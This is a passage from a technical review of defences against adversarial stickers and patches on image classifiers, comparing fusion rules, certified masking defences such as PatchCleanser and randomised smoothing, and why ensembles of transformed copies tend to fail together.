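| 100 random, overlapping | threshold | 7.13 / 7.78 | 3.33 / 3.33 | 51.90 / 52.22 |
| 100 random, grid | threshold | 4.82 / 7.37 | 5.00 / 6.67 | 49.91 / 50.35 |
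| 6 random, overlapping | inpainting | 18.36 / 17.62 | 7.17 / 3.50 | 55.60 / 57.06 |
| 6 random, grid | inpainting | 34.44 / 35.01 | 4.67 / 3.17 | 64.88 / 65.93 |
| 100 random, overlapping | inpainting | 13.62 / 24.15 | 0 / 1.67 | 56.81 / 61.24 |
| 100 random, grid | inpainting | 41.29 / 41.02 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 70.31 / 70.43 |

Softmax fusion has the higher PDA in 11 of the 12 pairs and the higher defence rate in 8. Majority vote leads on PDA only for inpainting with estimated masks, by 0.23 points. The biggest difference is for threshold recolouring with the same masks, where softmax fusion leads by almost 15 points. In the strongest setting with random masks, the two rules are 0.12 points apart.

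Much of softmax fusion's advantage comes from signs without stickers, where it has the smaller classification drop in eight pairs and the same drop in two. On attacked signs, it leads clearly in only two pairs, by more than 10 points in each: threshold recolouring with estimated masks and inpainting with 100 overlapping random masks.

One possible reason is that these stickers did not make the classifier very confident. In the lab test by Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier gave the stickered stop sign an average probability of about 62% for "speed limit 45", ranging from 37% to 79%. "Stop" was the second most likely class in 13 of the 15 positions. Softmax fusion is most vulnerable when the classifier gives the wrong class a probability near 1 on compromised copies, and the probabilities for these photographs were rarely that high. Zhao and Stamm did not publish the probabilities for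 their own copies, so this explanation is a guess.

### Parallel against sequential defence

With estimated masks, the sequential defence did much better than the parallel defence. It inpainted all six areas of one image in turn and corrected 70.00% of the attacked photographs. The parallel defence used the same six masks but treated each of several copies only once, and it corrected about 35% with either fusion rule. The sequential defence lost one sixth of the clean images, while the parallel defence lost none, but its PDA was still higher, at 76.67% against 67.80% for the parallel defence with majority vote.

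If the defender has inferred the attacker's label correctly, exactly one of the six masks belongs to the right combination of true sign and wrong label. That mask alone corrected 67.78% of the attacked photographs. A mask picked at random from the six corrected 28.15%, which implies that the other five averaged only about 20%. The parallel defence therefore had, on average, fewer than two correct copies out of six to work with, whereas in a sequential defence the right mask needs no support from the others. Voting over all six still raised the defence rate from 28.15% for a random mask to 35.60%, and it removed the 5.56% loss on clean images that a random mask caused.

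A single well-chosen copy did slightly better than all six fused. Zhao and Stamm ranked the masks by the probability the classifier gave each possible true sign, because they reasoned that stickers push an image just past the boundary of its own class. The top-ranked mask alone corrected 37.80%. Using the top two in sequence corrected 63.36%, and the top three 70.01%, with no loss on clean images. The three-mask version's PDA of 85.01% was the highest of any defence that used estimated masks. They did not run a parallel defence with the same three masks, so some of the sequential version's lead over the parallel results comes from better masks.

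Random masks reversed the result. With 100 grid masks and inpainting, the parallel defence had a PDA of 70.43% under softmax fusion, and the sequential defence had 30.27%. The formula gives 31.27% for the sequential defence, so the printed figure is probably an error. The sequential defence corrected 25.53% of attacked images but mislabelled 63% of clean ones, and 84.5% of clean ones with overlapping windows.

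The size of the masks explains the damage. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, used the same network design on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Zhao and Stamm's window settings fit that size. Their best setting for the parallel defence was windows of 8 pixels over 62.5% of the image, which would be 10 blocks out of 16. If the defender applied six such masks in sequence, a given block would have about a 0.3% chance of never being covered. Zhao and Stamm tuned the sequential defence separately and may have used lighter masks for it, but lighter masks would not have prevented the damage. Even if each mask covers only a quarter of the grid, the lightest setting they tried, a block's chance of staying uncovered through 100 masks is less than one in a trillion. Long before the last mask, the algorithm is filling gaps using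 pixels it generated earlier.

Each copy in the parallel defence leaves a different set of 6 of its 16 blocks untouched, so most copies probably still contain part of the attack. If the stickers lie in two blocks, a random mask over 10 blocks covers both with probability $\frac{10}{16}\cdot\frac{9}{15}$, or 37.5%. A majority vote can still succeed if half of the sticker pattern is not enough to fool the classifier, or if the classifier gives the compromised copies different wrong labels.

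Larger masks would cover the stickers more often but leave too little of the sign for the classifier. When Zhao and Stamm raised the masked share from 62.5% to 75%, the defence rate under softmax fusion rose from 41.02% to 47.01%, but the classification drop also rose, from 0.17% to 25%.

### How much depends on a single sign

Zhao and Stamm do not state how many clean images they used to measure the classification drop. They photographed six bare signs at eleven angles each, giving 66 images. Yet with fixed estimated masks, every drop is zero, one sixth or one third, which suggests that they used only six images, one per sign. If they did use all 66, the losses would have to be multiples of eleven, most simply because one or two signs failed at every angle. In either case, one sign accounts for 8.33 points of PDA.

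That is enough to decide several comparisons. In all three recolouring tests with estimated masks, majority vote lost one more clean sign than softmax fusion did. Without that extra loss, softmax fusion's lead would shrink from 9.3 points to 1.0 for white paint and from 14.7 to 6.4 for threshold recolouring. For black paint, majority vote would be ahead by about half a point.

In the parallel tests with random masks, every classification drop is a multiple of 1/600, which is consistent with six images each going through 100 random draws. Repeating the draws reduces the effect of chance mask placement, but there are still only six signs. If so, softmax fusion leads by 0.12 points in the strongest random-mask setting because it made one error in 600 on clean images, while majority vote made four. Majority vote corrected slightly more of the attacked images. Zhao and Stamm attribute this best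 result to "majority vote", although the label and figures next to it belong to softmax fusion. The mistake matters little because the two rules are practically tied there.

The twelve pairs also share the same signs and photographs, so eleven wins out of twelve is much weaker evidence than it would be if the experiments were independent.

The absolute figures are probably too high as well. For each defence with random masks, Zhao and Stamm tried different window sizes and masked shares and reported the combination with the highest PDA. They don't mention using separate images for this search, so the settings may be partly tuned to the photographs used for scoring. The best combination had a PDA of 70.43%. With the same window size, PDA was 66.34% at a masked share of 50% and 61.01% at 75%.

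The estimated masks had a similar advantage. The right estimated mask scored 67.78%, exactly the same as the mask of the known sticker positions, so it was presumably the mask used to place the stickers. A real defender would have to predict a layout chosen by someone else, who may use a different method. The test also limited the true sign to the six that Zhao and Stamm owned. A defender who had to consider every class would need more masks, and fewer of the copies would have the right one.

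The most serious gap in the test is that no attacker adapted to the defence by looking for an arrangement of stickers that survives inpainting or wins the vote. Chiang and colleagues measured the effect of adaptive attacks on two of the older defences that Zhao and Stamm used for comparison. Local gradient smoothing, which dampens areas of sharp contrast, had a robust accuracy of 78% under a patch attack that ignored the defence, but 14% under one that took it into account. Digital watermarking, which finds and masks suspicious regions, fell from 56% to 13%. Those results are for single patches on ImageNet photographs, so they don't predict how far Zhao and Stamm's figures would fall, but they are a good reason to treat the 41% defence rate as an upper estimate.

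### Related work before and since

Zhao and Stamm wrote that they knew of no defence designed for multi-sticker attacks. Wu and colleagues had already tested one against simulated versions of the same stickers, on 40 images of stop signs. They retrained the network on images with small adversarial rectangles, and its robust accuracy stayed above 90%. They also tried randomised smoothing, whose best version reached slightly above 60%. These numbers are not directly comparable with Zhao and Stamm's, because the stickers were digital and all the signs were stop signs, but they suggest that retraining the classifier can achieve more than fusing the outputs of an unchanged one.

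There appears to be no published replication of the road-sign experiment. Drexel University's catalogue lists five citations for Zhao and Stamm's chapter, and the only extended treatment seems to be Zhao's own doctoral dissertation, *Understanding new threats against digital forensics and computer vision systems*. Other researchers have taken different approaches to stickered signs. *RED* (2024) proposes giving signs a colourful grid background and includes tests on rebuilt physical signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks that place simple stickers in the same position on every sign.

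*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of masked copies. It used 2,000 images of German signs, a single digital patch per image and a more elaborate fusion rule than a vote. With a small, normally trained network, a mask at the edge of the image caused about 3% errors, while each of the four masks over the centre caused 50–59%, because it hid the digits or symbol that identifies the sign. On attacked images, the defence lowered the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-50, from 76.6% to 74.6%. For a ResNet-50 trained on masked signs, the defence raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%. The patches, like Zhao and Stamm's stickers, were designed against the undefended classifier. Zhao and Stamm never retrained their classifier on masked or inpainted signs, so some of the errors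 they measured may come from that lack of training and not from the fusion rules.

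## What can be guaranteed when an attack reaches only part of the image?

Zhao and Stamm's defence rates hold only for the stickers they tried. For some defences, researchers can prove a result that covers every attack of a stated kind, including adaptive ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds. When the attack is a patch, the proof usually starts from the geometric fact that a small patch can appear in only a limited number of copies if the defender divides up the image in the right way.

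### Counting the bands a patch can touch

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes each defended copy by keeping one vertical band of the image, $s$ columns wide, and blanking out the rest. A band can start at any column, and one that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image $w$ columns wide gives $w$ copies. The label comes from a majority vote over the copies.

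Suppose the patch is $m$ columns wide and starts at column $i$. A band that starts at column $x$ contains part of the patch only if $x$ lies between $i-s+1$ and $i+m-1$. Wherever the patch sits, that range contains

$$D = m + s - 1$$

starting positions. On all the other bands, the classifier receives exactly the pixels it would have received without the attack, so its output cannot change. Levine and Feizi state the result for square patches, but the argument never uses the patch's height. A strip $m$ columns wide that ran from top to bottom would touch no more bands than a square.

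Since each moved vote cuts the margin by 2, no such patch can change the label if the true class leads every rival by more than $2D$ votes. CIFAR-10 images are 32 columns wide, which gives 32 bands. With a patch 5 columns wide and bands of 4, $D$ is 8, so the lead must exceed 16. A vote of 26 to 6 is safe because the attacker can only reduce it to 18 to 14, but a vote of 23 to 9 could become 15 to 17. At 24 to 8, the attacker can force a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the lower-numbered class, so that vote is safe only if the true class has a lower number than its rival.

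An image that fails this test is not necessarily vulnerable, because the simple bound ignores where the votes are. To overturn a 23-to-9 vote outright, the attacker needs eight neighbouring bands that all give the right label. If the nine wrong votes are spread out so that every run of eight bands includes at least two of them, a patch can change at most six correct votes, and the true class still wins by 17 to 15.

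A wider band shows more of the object, but a patch then touches more of the bands. On CIFAR-10 validation images, one-column bands gave 72.6% clean accuracy and 50.9% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches. Four columns gave 84.0% and 58.1%, and eleven gave 92.3% and 45.1%. On separate test images, the four-column version had 83.82% clean accuracy and 57.58% certified accuracy. Both accuracies were much lower on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy against 42-by-42-pixel patches was 13.9%.

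The defense depends on each copy keeping adjacent pixels. Levine and Feizi also tested their earlier method, in which each copy keeps pixels chosen at random from across the image. A 5-by-5 patch appears in about 72% of the copies that keep 50 random pixels, but in only 25% of the copies that keep a four-column band, even though each band contains 128 pixels. With 50 random pixels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was zero.

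The voting rule also differs slightly from a plain majority vote. The network votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so a band can contribute several votes or none. This does not weaken the proof, since changing a band still alters each class's total by at most one. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits leave many bands completely black, the threshold raised the best certified accuracy on validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%, because the network no longer had to guess a class for empty bands. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every band shows something, the threshold changed this accuracy by less than one percentage point.

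### When the right answers are a minority

Keeping only a four-column band discards seven eighths of a CIFAR-10 image, which lowers clean accuracy. Masking a small area instead keeps most of the image but leaves the patch visible in most of the copies.

*Minority Reports Defense* uses the positions of the masks to deal with this. For a 28-by-28 MNIST digit and a patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels, the defence slides a 7-by-7 mask over the image one pixel at a time, producing 484 copies (22 × 22). The mask is two pixels wider and taller than the largest patch, so it hides the patch completely in three horizontal and three vertical positions. Nine of the copies are therefore clean, and their mask positions form a 3-by-3 block.

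The defence examines every 3-by-3 group of neighbouring copies. For each class, it takes the nine probabilities, drops the lowest and averages the other eight. If the average reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the group votes for that class; otherwise it abstains. Dropping the lowest probability keeps one bad copy from preventing a vote that the other eight support. If all the groups that vote choose the same class, the system returns that class. If groups vote for different classes, it treats the image as attacked and returns no label.

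Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one group consists entirely of copies in which the mask hides the patch. If that group votes for the right class, the system detects the attack whenever the attacker makes another group vote for a wrong class, and otherwise returns the right label. The proof requires every group to vote for the right class on the clean image, because the attacker could place the patch where an abstaining group's masks would hide it.

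Raising the threshold reduces false alarms on clean images but leaves more abstaining groups for an attacker to exploit. On CIFAR-10, the highest threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, an intermediate one gave 90.6% and 62.1%, and the lowest gave 78.8% and 77.6%. "Certified" here means that the system either labels the attacked image correctly or raises an alarm, so an attacker can still prevent it from answering. These figures therefore aren't comparable with Levine and Feizi's.

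The classifier also has to work on masked images. *Minority Reports Defense* reports that without training on such images the scheme was "extremely ineffective". The training barely changed accuracy on unmasked images, which was 92.5% on CIFAR-10 with or without it.

### Settling a disagreement with a second mask

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) can recover the right label when only a minority of the copies give it, and it always returns a label. It uses a fixed set of masks, normally 36 in a 6-by-6 grid, that are large enough and close enough together for at least one to cover the patch wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch on a 224-by-224-pixel image, the paper's formula gives 64-by-64-pixel masks placed up to 33 pixels apart.

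In the first round, the system classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If every copy gets the same label, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it examines each copy whose label differs from the most common one. It adds each mask in the set to that copy, one at a time, and classifies the results. If all the results have the same label as the copy had in the first round, the system returns that label. If not, it discards the copy and tries the next. If no copy passes, it returns the most common label from the first round.

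Suppose the classifier labels 33 masked copies of a patched stop sign "speed limit", two "yield" and one "stop". In the "stop" copy, the mask covers the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of a clean sign, and the label stays "stop" wherever that mask is placed. In the "yield" copies, the patch is still at least partly visible. When one of the second masks covers it, the label changes to "stop", and the system discards the copy because its labels no longer agree. The system therefore returns "stop", even though only one of the 36 copies first received that label.

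To prove that this works for a given image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 single masks, or 666 predictions. If all are correct, an attack cannot make the first round unanimously wrong, because at least one mask removes the patch. A wrong label also cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and restores the right label. Finally, the system cannot fall back on a wrong majority, because it would first have examined the copy whose mask removes the patch, and that copy would have passed.

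This improved both clean and certified accuracy. With a vision transformer, a common type of image network, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% with no defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. In the same comparison, Levine and Feizi's bands had 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy. Part of the gain comes from the newer network, but that network had learned from whole images, so it would not have helped the band method as much without retraining.

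Xiang and colleagues also ran the *Minority Reports* method with the same masks and network. It certified up to 74.3% of images if alarms count as successes. But when they tuned it to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only about 60%, so the option to raise an alarm brought no clear advantage in that setting.

The second round takes time, and with 36 masks the system needed 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. These timings are from 2021 and would be shorter on current hardware, although the number of predictions would be the same.

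PatchCleanser's proof fails for an image if even one pair of masks hides what distinguishes its class from another, which is a problem for road signs. Saxena and colleagues found that with normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs. With their small network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. They then trained the networks on images with two of the defence's masks applied, choosing masks near the centre more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50, without a change to the fusion rule. The retrained ResNet-50 had 93.7% clean accuracy with the defence in place, compared with 96.1% before. Its measured accuracy under attack was 85.7%. A patch designed against the defence could lower that, but not below 60.0% on these images.

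### Several stickers and other assumptions

All the certified figures so far assume one patch of known maximum size. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the masks may not cover it and the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues found that assuming a larger patch hardly affected clean accuracy but gradually lowered certified accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 46.1% for a 64-by-64 patch to 20.5% for a 112-by-112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

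The shape and number of patches matter even when their total area stays the same. To allow for any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues built masks for six shapes, from long and flat to tall and narrow, which together cover every such rectangle. For two separate patches, they combined masks in pairs so that at least one pair covers both patches wherever they are. The classifier must then be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there would be 82,251 combinations, including those that use a mask more than once. The researchers tested these cases on 500 images from each dataset, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

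| What the attacker may place | ImageNette, certified | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of pixels | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% of pixels | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Splitting a 2% patch into two separate halves lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points. A certificate for one square patch does not apply to Zhao and Stamm's stickered signs unless one mask can cover all the stickers.

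Levine and Feizi's bands give a weaker guarantee against two stickers. If the stickers are far enough apart horizontally, they can touch $2D$ bands, which is 16 out of 32 in the earlier example. They could then turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. One-column bands would reduce the number to 10, and a vote of 27 to 5 would be safe, but the classifier would have to recognise the object from a single column of pixels. Stickers placed directly above one another touch the same bands, so the guarantee is the same as for one sticker.

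More recent work still assumes a single patch but changes other parts of the scheme. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts double masking to classifiers that can return several labels for one image, and still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label classifiers. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) again uses copies that keep only a band of columns, but certifies that the true class stays among the top $k$ predictions. This guarantee is weaker but useful when a person or another program chooses from a shortlist.

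Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask* a much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser's, at 75.5%, with 84.5% clean accuracy, on ImageNet against one 2% patch. They use a single round of masks, arranged so that six masks cover each possible patch. If the copies disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. More images pass because each copy loses only one 48-by-48 area, whereas PatchCleanser's certificate requires the classifier to be correct with two 64-by-64 masks applied at once.

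*CertMask*'s result is less clearly a guarantee. Its four theorems concern how many masks cover a patch, and none proves that the voting rule then returns the right label. Suppose the classifier gives "stop" on all six copies whose masks cover the patch, and also on a seventh copy where the patch is still visible. "Stop" then appears seven times instead of exactly six, so the system returns the most common label, which may be the attacker's. An attacker might also make a wrong label appear exactly six times. Unless Lyu and colleagues have a further argument that excludes these cases, *CertMask*'s 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's proven 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues do say that the masks cover several patches only if the patches are close together.

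*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a system in use receives images that may already contain a patch. The system could try to certify such an image by checking that every pair of masks leaves the classifier's label unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the original image would have passed this check, an attacked version that fools the classifier always fails it, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the attacked image.

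The solution relies on the attacked image differing from the clean original in only one patch-sized area. If the system can show that no further change to one such area of the received image would alter its answer, the answer must also hold for the clean original. An attacked image with another such change may contain two patches, so the system has to use more masks, up to four at a time. With a patch size of 16 pixels, it certified 35.1% of attacked ImageNet images, while the existing method PatchCURE certified none. The proof assumes that the incoming image contains at most one patch and that the patch fits within a known square.

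### Attacks that touch every copy

An attack that changes every pixel reaches all 32 of Levine and Feizi's bands, so their proof guarantees nothing against it. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the defended network did somewhat worse than an undefended one under a faint pattern covering the whole image.

For such attacks, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee based on random noise instead of geometry. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy and take a majority vote. Every copy contains the attack, but if the attack is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the attacked image look much like noisy copies of the original. This limits how much each class's share of the votes can change.

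Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy of the original gets the leading class and $p_B$ the highest probability for any other class. If the attack moves the image by a distance $d$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values, the leading class keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. No rival can rise above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. The two bounds meet at

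$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

and no attack with $d$ smaller than $R$ can change the label. If $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $R$ is about 0.32. At half that distance, the leading class still has a probability of at least 74%.

In practice, the defender can't compute $p_A$ exactly and estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. Levine and Feizi, by contrast, can classify all 32 bands and know the exact count. Taking more noisy copies improves the estimate but does not make the attack reach fewer of them. Adding more noise to each copy increases $R$ if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the image harder to classify, which tends to lower $p_A$.

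With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by about 1.5 steps out of 255, well below the usual limit of 8. A guarantee for this distance offers almost no protection against a sticker, because turning one pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.73.

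## Why do separately defended copies fail together?

A faint pattern over the whole image reaches every defended copy, so the label cannot be protected by relying on untouched copies. Combining the copies' decisions can still help if the pattern causes different copies to be misclassified on different images. How much combining helps depends on how often a single copy fails and how often the copies fail on the same images.

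### What voting does to an error rate

Start with two classes and an odd number $k$ of copies, each wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$B_k(p) = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With five copies, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time if each copy has a 30% error rate, but 68.3% of the time if each has a 60% error rate. Voting amplifies whichever answer most copies tend to give, so it raises the error rate when the copies are usually wrong.

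Copies of one image are not independent. A simple way to model this is to let them share one fate with probability $\rho$, so that either all are wrong (with probability $p$) or all are right. The rest of the time they fail independently. The vote is then wrong with probability

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,B_k(p),$$

and $\rho$ is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The table gives the error rate of the vote for $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

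| Copies | $p$ = 30%, independent | $p$ = 30%, $\rho$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 60%, independent | $p$ = 60%, $\rho$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 23.2% | 68.3% | 64.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 18.9% | 75.3% | 67.7% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 15.9% | 84.6% | 72.3% |
| Limit | 0% | 15% | 100% | 80% |

If each copy has a 30% error rate, adding copies can't bring the combined error rate below 15%, because half of the time the defender in effect has only one copy. Going from five copies to 25 takes five times as much computation and lowers the combined error rate by about seven percentage points.

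In this model, voting at a 30% error rate is never worse than using one copy, but an attacker can cause failures that make it worse. If an attack defeats exactly three of the five copies on half of the images and none on the other half, the copies are still wrong 30% of the time on average, but the vote is wrong 50% of the time. The copies' average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the vote's error rate unless one also knows on how many images most of the copies fail.

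With more than two classes, wrong copies can disagree with one another. If five copies are each wrong 60% of the time and no two wrong copies ever give the same label, two correct copies are enough to win the vote. The vote is then wrong 33.7% of the time, counting ties as errors, compared with 68.3% for two classes. If the attacker steers every copy to the same wrong class, the error rate returns to 68.3%. Copies can also agree on a wrong label without an attack designed to make them agree, as in Ding and colleagues' consensus test with VGG-16.

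### One alteration for many transformations

One reason the copies fail together is that the same classifier labels them all. If some pattern wrongly pushes the network towards "speed limit", it does so on every copy in which the pattern survives. The defences also tend to be similar. Blurring, compressing and shrinking an image all remove fine detail and keep coarse structure, so an alteration that survives one of them has a good chance of surviving the others.

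An attacker can also look for such alterations on purpose. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the principle under the name *expectation over transformation*: choose a single alteration that works well on average over all the transformations the image might go through. If $T$ is the distribution of transformations, $c$ the wrong class and $p_c$ the classifier's probability for it, the attacker wants the alteration $\delta$, within the agreed limit on its size, that maximises

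$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log p_c\big(t(I+\delta)\big)\big].$$

For a fixed set of copies, this average is the logarithm of the product rule's score for class $c$, divided by the number of copies. If the attacker raises it enough, the classifier gives the wrong class a high probability on nearly every copy, so voting and softmax fusion also fail.

This makes drawing more random copies less useful. The attacker only needs to know the range of crops or rotations the defender draws from, not which ones will be drawn. Because the attacker has already averaged over that range, even a hundred draws from it only give the defender more copies of the kind the attack already accounts for.

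The best-known demonstration is a 3D-printed turtle with a specially designed surface, described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). A classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" from most angles. Each photograph of it is a different transformation of the same surface, so a vote over several photographs would usually have returned "rifle" too. Athalye and colleagues used the same principle to break Guo and colleagues' randomised transformations, and obtained the wrong label they wanted on every image.

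### Combining a few weak defences

Athalye and colleagues remarked that combined defences are usually little stronger than their strongest component. They relied on *Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations against an attacker with full knowledge of each. The networks are small and long outdated, but the experiments directly measure how much a combination adds.

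One of the combinations, feature squeezing, is close to a parallel defence. The same classifier runs on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. If the three sets of probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the image. Its designers chose these two treatments because reducing the colour levels erases small changes to many pixels, while smoothing erases large changes to a few. Against attackers who ignored the defence, a simplified version without the colour-reduced copy correctly identified 98.8% of MNIST images and 87.5% of CIFAR-10 images as attacked or clean.

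He et al. fooled the full system on every image they tried. The table gives the average size of the alteration, measured as the distance between the original and the altered image.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination required alterations 23% larger than fooling its stronger part. On CIFAR-10, the combination apparently required smaller alterations than colour reduction alone. A combination is unlikely to be easier to fool than one of its parts, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed some smaller alterations that would have worked. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average disagreement score than the unaltered ones (0.168 versus 0.225). Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence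 that an image is clean if the attacker knows the system checks for it.

The second combination had 21 networks for MNIST, one trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists trained on subsets. Warren He and colleagues made the general network and every relevant specialist return the same wrong digit. This required alterations 81% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. For the third, they combined three separately published attack detectors and flagged an image if any one of them did. This increased the necessary alteration on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18.

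They then checked whether attacks designed to evade one detector also evaded the others. Attacks on the detector by Gong and colleagues also evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, but attacks on Feinman's detector evaded Gong's only 21% of the time. A weak detector therefore adds little to a strong one, because most attacks that evade the strong one also evade the weak one.

He et al. conclude that combining weak defences does not significantly improve robustness. In their experiments, combinations usually forced the attacker to change the image more, by 23% to 81%, but the changes needed were so small to begin with that this increase hardly matters. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, almost ten times the distance needed to evade all three detectors.

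### Twenty-two transformations

Meng and colleagues designed *ATHENA* in 2020 on the view that many diverse weak defences might work where small sets of them fail. Using their 22 CIFAR-100 networks, each trained for a different transformation, they compared majority vote, top-two voting and logit averaging with picking one network at random. The expected error rate of a random pick is the average over all 22 networks. They counted errors only on images that the undefended network labelled correctly before the attack.

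Fusion helped a great deal against attackers unaware of the defence. Under one attack, JSMA, which changes the pixels that most affect the decision, a randomly chosen network was wrong on 52.25% of images and logit averaging on 34.64%. A single adversarially trained network was wrong on 50.4%, which beat more than 69% of the 22 individual networks. Fusion probably helped because there were 100 classes, and there is no particular reason for an attack designed against another network to push these 22 towards the same wrong label. With two classes and independent errors, a vote among networks that are wrong 52% of the time would do worse than one of them.

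The networks also failed on different images. Under the strongest version of another attack, individual networks' error rates ranged from 27.5% to 85.8%. In most tests, all four ways of using the 22 networks, even random choice, beat both the adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing. Random choice under JSMA was an exception. In the strongest settings of four other attacks, even the best fusion rule did 2 to 4 points worse than the better of those two defences.

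Meng and colleagues tested whether the variety of transformations matters or only the number of networks. They compared sets of mixed transformations with sets made only of shifts or only of rotations, using averaged outputs and five random draws of each. Adding networks usually lowered the error rate for every type of set. On CIFAR-100, the mixed sets did best, with error rates at least 20% below those of the next best. Rotations helped little on CIFAR-100 but worked well on MNIST against all but one attack, so which single type works depends on the images.

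They also proposed a measure of diversity. If $S_i$ is the set of attacked images that network $i$ labels correctly, it is

$$\psi = \min_i |S_i| - \Big|\bigcap_i S_i\Big|.$$

Two networks that are each right on 60 of 100 images have a diversity score of 0 if they are right on the same 60, and 40 if they have only 20 of those images in common. When Meng and colleagues enlarged random sets from two networks to 14, diversity tended to rise and the worst set's error rate fell, from 50% to 26% under one attack. Because size and diversity rose together, the test can't separate their effects, and the researchers call it far from comprehensive.

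Varying the transformations was not enough to make majority vote effective when the classifiers were weak. In a version for MNIST with 71 linear classifiers, only six classified at least 90% of images correctly under the strongest setting of one attack. When neural networks were used instead, every one classified more than 90% of images correctly.

An attacker who knew about the vote could still defeat it on up to 71.8% of images, but only by changing them visibly. Meng and colleagues stress that this took 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as attacking the undefended network. They also report that a separate detector caught 89.8% of such attacks on MNIST. However, the attack on *ATHENA* was not designed to evade that detector, which was adapted from Feinman's, and attacks aimed at other detectors had evaded Feinman's more than 90% of the time.

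The 71.8% probably understates what a determined attacker could do. To save time, the researchers built the attack from a fast one-step method instead of a stronger iterative one. They also tried expectation over transformation, averaging over the networks as well as the transformations. This attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew a larger share of the networks. It did so without larger changes to the image, but it took more computation.

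Diversity helped more against an attacker who could only send images and read the labels. One version of *ATHENA* averaged the probabilities from 12 networks. With 100 to 5,000 queries, the attacker's alterations against this version were 1.4 to 16 times as large as those against the undefended network.

All of these results come from networks with separate weights. Sending 22 transformed copies through one network would need far less memory, but the copies would share more weaknesses. Meng and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their error rates are better read as optimistic estimates for a single network.

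### Fooling several networks at once

Different networks can still fail together too. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) created altered images that each fooled three well-known ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4). A two-out-of-three vote on the label therefore fails on such an image. Making one took about four minutes on a machine with four graphics processors.

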